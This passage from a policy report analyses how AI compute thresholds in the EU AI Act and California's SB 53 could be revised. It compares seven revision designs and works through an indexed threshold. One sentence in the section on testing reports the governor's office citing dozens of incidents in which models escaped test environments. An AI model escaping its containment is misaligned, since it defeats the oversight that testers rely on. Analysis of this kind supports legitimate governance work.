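Supporters of compute thresholds can accept most of these criticisms. Ansari finds that later work is moving towards a position like Heim and Koessler's, that compute is useful as a first filter but cannot be a whole regulatory system. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn are closer to this view than their title suggests. They accept the need for a clear line, because a test with several qualitative parts would leave developers unsure whether the law applied to them.

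A fixed compute threshold keeps the Commission's workload small only while few models exceed it. Epoch's list had 33 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP in mid-2025, and Kumar and Manning's central forecast is for five times as many by the end of 2028. If the Commission has to consider each one, it will need more staff or have to examine each model less closely.

A fixed compute threshold will capture more harmless models as training runs grow and miss more dangerous ones as efficiency improves. A second test can exempt the harmless models that cross the threshold, but it does not catch the dangerous ones below it.

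EU law addresses both problems, since a developer can contest the presumption and the Commission can designate a smaller model. The definition of a frontier model in the American state laws includes neither provision. The argument for a crude filter therefore supports the European threshold better than the American one, even though the European figure of 10^25 is further behind the frontier. But the Commission can designate a smaller model only if it knows the model is dangerous, and the developer has no duty to report a model merely because it might be dangerous.

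## Ways to write a threshold that can be revised

A revision clause specifies who may change a threshold, when, and on what grounds. The EU and California both included one for their compute thresholds. The European Commission can change the 10^25 threshold itself but has no deadline for deciding whether to do so. California's Department of Technology must review the 10^26 threshold by 1 January each year, starting in 2027, but can only make recommendations.

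The climate and laboratory cases suggest that a number is more likely to change when new evidence goes to a standing body that must decide by a certain date. Governments had set 2015 as the deadline for reviewing the temperature goal, and they tightened it that year after a two-year expert dialogue. NIH left its laboratory rules almost untouched for thirty months, then amended them about every three months once it had a procedure for doing so. But the small island states and the molecular biologists badly wanted those changes, and a review date would probably have achieved much less without that demand.

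### The Commission's duty to amend

Under Article 51(3) of the AI Act, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, the Commission "shall" amend the threshold "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art". The legislators gave better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of developments that might require a change.

Those examples can justify opposite changes, since better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold and cheaper computing is a reason to raise it. The phrase "state of the art" seems to favour raising the threshold as the leading models use more compute. But the words "when necessary" leave the timing to the Commission, so it would be hard to prove that it had broken its duty by waiting.

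The Commission makes such a change through a delegated act, which it can adopt without a new law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, normally have three months to object and can extend that to six. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) want governments to be able to halt large training runs, and they present this procedure as a way to revise limits quickly.

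Revision has not been quick so far. In February 2026 the Commission listed a review of the compute threshold among its priorities for the year, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). It gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk, which it would presumably use to designate smaller models. Two months later Bertuzzi found no commitment to a new figure, and saw the issue as an early test of whether the EU could combine adaptable rules with legal predictability.

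The July amendments to the Act did not change the threshold. They gave companies more time to prepare for the rules on high-risk AI systems but did not suspend the duties on general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that from August the Commission could restrict a model's access to the market and fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

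By October the Commission was reviewing answers from more than 30 companies about their safety measures, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, defended the Act's ability to keep up with developments, pointing to advice from a scientific panel of 60 experts. The panel can also alert the Commission to a dangerous model below the threshold. The EU therefore has a standing body and a steady supply of evidence to help it revise the threshold, but no deadline for doing so.

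As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have amended the threshold or designated a model below it. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), published on 20 November, describes the year's changes as later deadlines, new prohibitions and stronger enforcement tools. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, so any designation should become public, though perhaps not immediately.

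The Commission has a reasonable excuse for the delay, since introducing a new threshold just as fines became possible would have confused the companies it was about to supervise. That excuse will weaken with time, but Article 51(3) would still allow the Commission to use the 2023 figure in 2030.

### California's yearly recommendations

Senator Wiener's SB 53 originally had a stronger revision clause, which let the state's attorney general update the definition of a large developer by regulation. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection expected this to keep the bill "responsive to technological advancements". In September 2025 legislators removed the power and gave the Department of Technology an advisory role instead. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a later analysis by the committee, states that they removed it "to address opposition concerns". The committee justified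 the weaker arrangement, too, as keeping the bill "responsive to technological advancements".

At the same time, legislators also raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million, dropped independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry.

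The department must advise on whether three of the law's definitions need updating and, if so, how. They define a frontier model, a developer that trains one, and a large developer that has the heavier duties. The department can therefore reconsider the compute figure and the revenue test together. But the legislature doesn't have to act on the advice, and most new California laws take effect only on the following 1 January. If the department recommends a figure at the end of 2026 and legislators pass it at their usual pace, it would take effect in January 2028. If the figure was meant to follow the frontier, it would by then be about five times too low at Epoch AI's estimated growth rate for frontier training compute.

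The purpose does seem to be to follow the frontier. In the findings of *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the California Legislature wrote that the law should track the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It also acknowledged that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. Bommasani and colleagues had advised policymakers to state the outcome they wanted before choosing a threshold, and to prepare to replace the metric as well as the value. The findings give the department a clearer aim than "state of the art" gives the Commission.

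The department's first recommendations were not due until 1 January 2027, and none appear to have come out by early December. The question of who should be covered had not been settled. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), which a group led by Scott Singer wrote for the Carnegie Endowment and published on 10 November, lists that question among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. One difficulty with expert review is that people who understand the subject well enough to review a threshold often go on to work for the companies or agencies it affects. Among the paper's contributors, one has since moved to the state office that receives incident reports, another has moved to Anthropic, and an adviser has moved to OpenAI.

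A week later Governor Newsom proposed much stricter rules. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) calls for mandatory state safety standards for all AI companies, independent testing throughout development, and a power to order emergency shutdowns. Developers would also have to disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December. If they adopt standards for every AI company, the 10^26 figure will matter less.

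### Seven designs

The EU relies on amendment by an agency and California on scheduled review, but legislators have other options.

| Design | Who acts | Evidence | Speed | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled expert review | Experts advise, legislators decide | Research, incidents, costs | A year or more | Legislators ignore the advice |
| Amendment by an agency or committee | A regulator, within limits set by law | The same, plus company records | Months | The regulator never starts, or gives in to pressure |
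| Automatic indexation | Nobody, once the formula is law | One published statistic | Yearly | The statistic stops matching the purpose |
| Relative line | A regulator announces it | The largest known training run | Yearly | Companies hide their largest runs |
| Expiry date | Legislators must renew the figure | Whatever they ask for | Fixed in advance | The duties lapse, or renewal becomes routine |
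| Capability test after a compute filter | Developers or auditors test, a regulator judges | Test results | Weeks or months per model | The tests miss the danger |
| Test on the company | Companies report their finances | Revenue, spending or staff | Yearly, with a delay | A small company trains a dangerous model |

A law can specify which threshold applies if the agency responsible for updating it doesn't act. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have let a state agency set new thresholds by regulation. If the agency had adopted none before 1 January 2027, the original definition would have stayed in force until it did, according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. That avoids a gap in the law, but it also lets an agency keep an outdated number by doing nothing.

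An expiry date removes that option, but it also helps anyone who wants no regulation, because they only have to block the renewal. Legislators could reduce this problem by specifying a replacement figure in advance. For example, if an unrenewed threshold of 10^26 fell automatically to 10^25, the largest developers would have a strong reason to ask for a timely review. Safety advocates would have less reason to want one, so the replacement figure determines who has to argue for change.

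**Indexing the wrong quantity.** SB 1047 would also have adjusted its dollar amounts for inflation every year. At 3 percent inflation, its $100 million training-cost test would rise to about $109 million in three years. The price of computing matters far more. If chip performance per dollar keeps rising by 49 percent a year, as Epoch AI estimates, the amount of computation that the adjusted sum can buy grows by a factor of

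1.03^3 × 1.49^3 ≈ 3.6

A cost threshold that starts out equivalent to 10^26 operations would rise to about 3.6 × 10^26 after three years. Over the same period, the compute used in frontier training runs would grow 125-fold at Epoch's central rate. Legislators who want the threshold to keep up with those runs would need to index it to training compute itself.

A regulator could set a threshold relative to other companies' models, covering any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run. Kumar and Manning forecast that this would cover 14 to 16 models a year, so the regulator's workload would stay roughly constant. But the regulator would have to know the size of the largest run. The threshold would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP if based on Grok 4, the largest run with a public estimate, but 10^26 FLOP if based on the 10^27 FLOP that David Sacks associates with the leading models.

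Companies would therefore have to report their training compute confidentially. They would also need protection from sudden changes, since one company's enormous training run could raise the threshold for everyone else. A regulator could announce the threshold each January, using the previous year's reports, so that developers know it before they start training.

Heim and Koessler would test the capabilities of models that exceed a compute threshold. The Center for Data Innovation would go further and define frontier models by their capabilities. It wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that works with companies on testing, to write the definition and update it regularly.

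Al Ramiah and colleagues object that nobody can test for a danger they have not thought of, so they would keep compute as the trigger. They would use broad capability tests to recalibrate it. When a model matches an earlier model's performance with less compute, regulators would lower the threshold, for instance in proportion:

new threshold = old threshold × (compute of the new model ÷ compute of the old one)

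This would keep the threshold near a fixed level of capability, but the result depends heavily on which models are compared. A regulator who relied on the comparison between Grok 4 and GPT-5 would have cut the threshold by 80 percent in a month, using compute estimates that could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Regulators would therefore have to average many comparisons. Al Ramiah and colleagues also call for a substantial safety margin, because the tests are imprecise.

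Testing has other weaknesses. An auditor who wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient. Rif Saurous of the testing organisation METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies, CalMatters reports. Newsom's experts suggested that state officials could assign auditors to companies instead. Testing can also be dangerous. The governor's office refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped from test environments.

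A threshold can be based on a company's revenue instead of a model's training compute. Revenue is easier to verify, and SB 53 includes the revenue of affiliates, so a large company can't avoid the heavier duties by training models through a subsidiary. But SB 53 uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, so a company that earned almost nothing last year and trains a frontier model this year has only the lighter duties until next January at the earliest.

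The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative published by the California Attorney General's Office, uses several measures, including a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI development, more than $500 million a year in AI research spending, and more than 500 AI staff. These would cover a well-funded laboratory with no product to sell. The list also includes a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, which a commission could adjust. A company test works well for exempting those who can't afford compliance, but a company's size is an even less direct measure of danger than compute.

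### An indexed rule over three years

Suppose California had indexed its threshold from 1 January 2026, the day SB 53 took effect, to serve the purpose legislators gave in their findings, which was to cover companies at the frontier and exempt those behind it. The statistics for this purpose are also better than those for tracking a given capability, because estimates of how fast the compute needed for a capability falls differ far too much to use in a formula.

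The simplest rule is to multiply the threshold by five every January. The table compares the threshold with the largest training run under two assumptions about growth, starting from Grok 4's estimated 5 × 10^26 in July 2025.

| 1 January | Indexed threshold | Largest run, growing fivefold a year | Largest run, growing twofold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^27 | 7.1 × 10^26 |
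| 2027 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 5.6 × 10^27 | 1.4 × 10^27 |
| 2028 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 2.8 × 10^28 | 2.8 × 10^27 |
| 2029 | 1.25 × 10^28 | 1.4 × 10^29 | 5.7 × 10^27 |

If growth continues at the old rate, the largest run stays about eleven times above the threshold and the rule works as intended. If growth slows to twofold a year, the threshold almost reaches the largest run in January 2028 and passes it at the next increase, in January 2029, after which the law covers no new models. Slower growth is a realistic possibility, because Sacks's figure of roughly 10^27 for the leading models of late 2026 is much closer to that path.

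A cap would solve the problem. Each January the threshold could rise to the indexed value or to a tenth of the largest run reported so far, whichever is lower. The indexed value always applies on the faster path, while on the slower path the cap applies and the threshold is 1.4 × 10^26 in 2027, 2.8 × 10^26 in 2028 and 5.7 × 10^26 in 2029. Kumar and Manning forecast that a threshold at a tenth of the largest run would cover about 15 new models a year. Epoch forecast that a fixed threshold of 10^26 would cover about 50 new models in 2027.

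The rule gives up any control over how capable an exempt model can be. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, then on the faster path a company could train a model in January 2029, just below the threshold, that would have required

1.25 × 10^28 × 3^3 ≈ 3.4 × 10^29

operations with the methods of January 2026. That is more than 3,000 times the original threshold. Even on the slower path, with the cap, it is about 150 times. If the models of 2026 can already help someone carry out a serious cyberattack, later models with the same ability would escape the law entirely, which is the risk from smaller companies that California's legislators acknowledged and left for another day.

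Two additions would limit the damage. The state could keep the duties for models it already covers, so that a model doesn't drop out because a rival trained a larger one. It could also give itself the Commission's power to designate a dangerous model below the threshold. Neither would help with a dangerous model that no official knows about.

### The case against easy revision

Companies plan large training runs months ahead, and a threshold that can change at any time makes it harder to know which rules will apply. European legislators gave some weight to this kind of concern in July 2026. Legal 500 notes that they postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to fixed dates, rather than until technical standards were ready. Companies therefore know when the rules will start, even if the standards that would help them comply are late.

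A regulator could answer most of this objection by applying each new figure only to training runs that begin a year or more after the announcement. But with a year's notice, the figure would be at least a year out of date when it took effect, which is a real drawback when training runs may grow fivefold in that time. An indexed rule has an advantage here if its formula uses a preset rate, because companies can calculate the future threshold themselves. The cap in the California example makes the threshold somewhat less predictable, since it depends on other companies' runs.

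Frequent reviews also give lobbyists more chances to influence the threshold. Large developers can afford to take part in every consultation, while start-ups and public-interest groups often can't. An agency that meets the same few companies every year may come to see the threshold as they do.

Making a threshold hard to revise doesn't keep lobbyists out, because they lobby over the revision clause instead. If they win, the original number lasts longer. In California, for example, opponents of SB 53 did not want an official to be able to revise the definition easily, presumably because the attorney general might have widened it. They preferred to leave the decision with the legislature, where change is slower and easier to block. Public proposals, published reasons and recorded votes, such as NIH adopted in 1978, seem to protect against lobbying better than making revision difficult does.

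The third objection is that a number that keeps changing is harder to coordinate on. Uncertainty about the threshold undermined cooperation in Barrett and Dannenberg's game, though crossing a compute threshold causes no sudden loss like the one in the game. In practice, a state that changed its figure alone would lose the advantages of matching the other two. The Center for Data Innovation expects legal definitions to diverge further over time, so it wants a federal one.

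The states could also agree to revise their figures together. California's yearly review provides a convenient date, but the Department of Technology reports only to California's legislature, and New York and Illinois would have to decide for themselves whether to follow.
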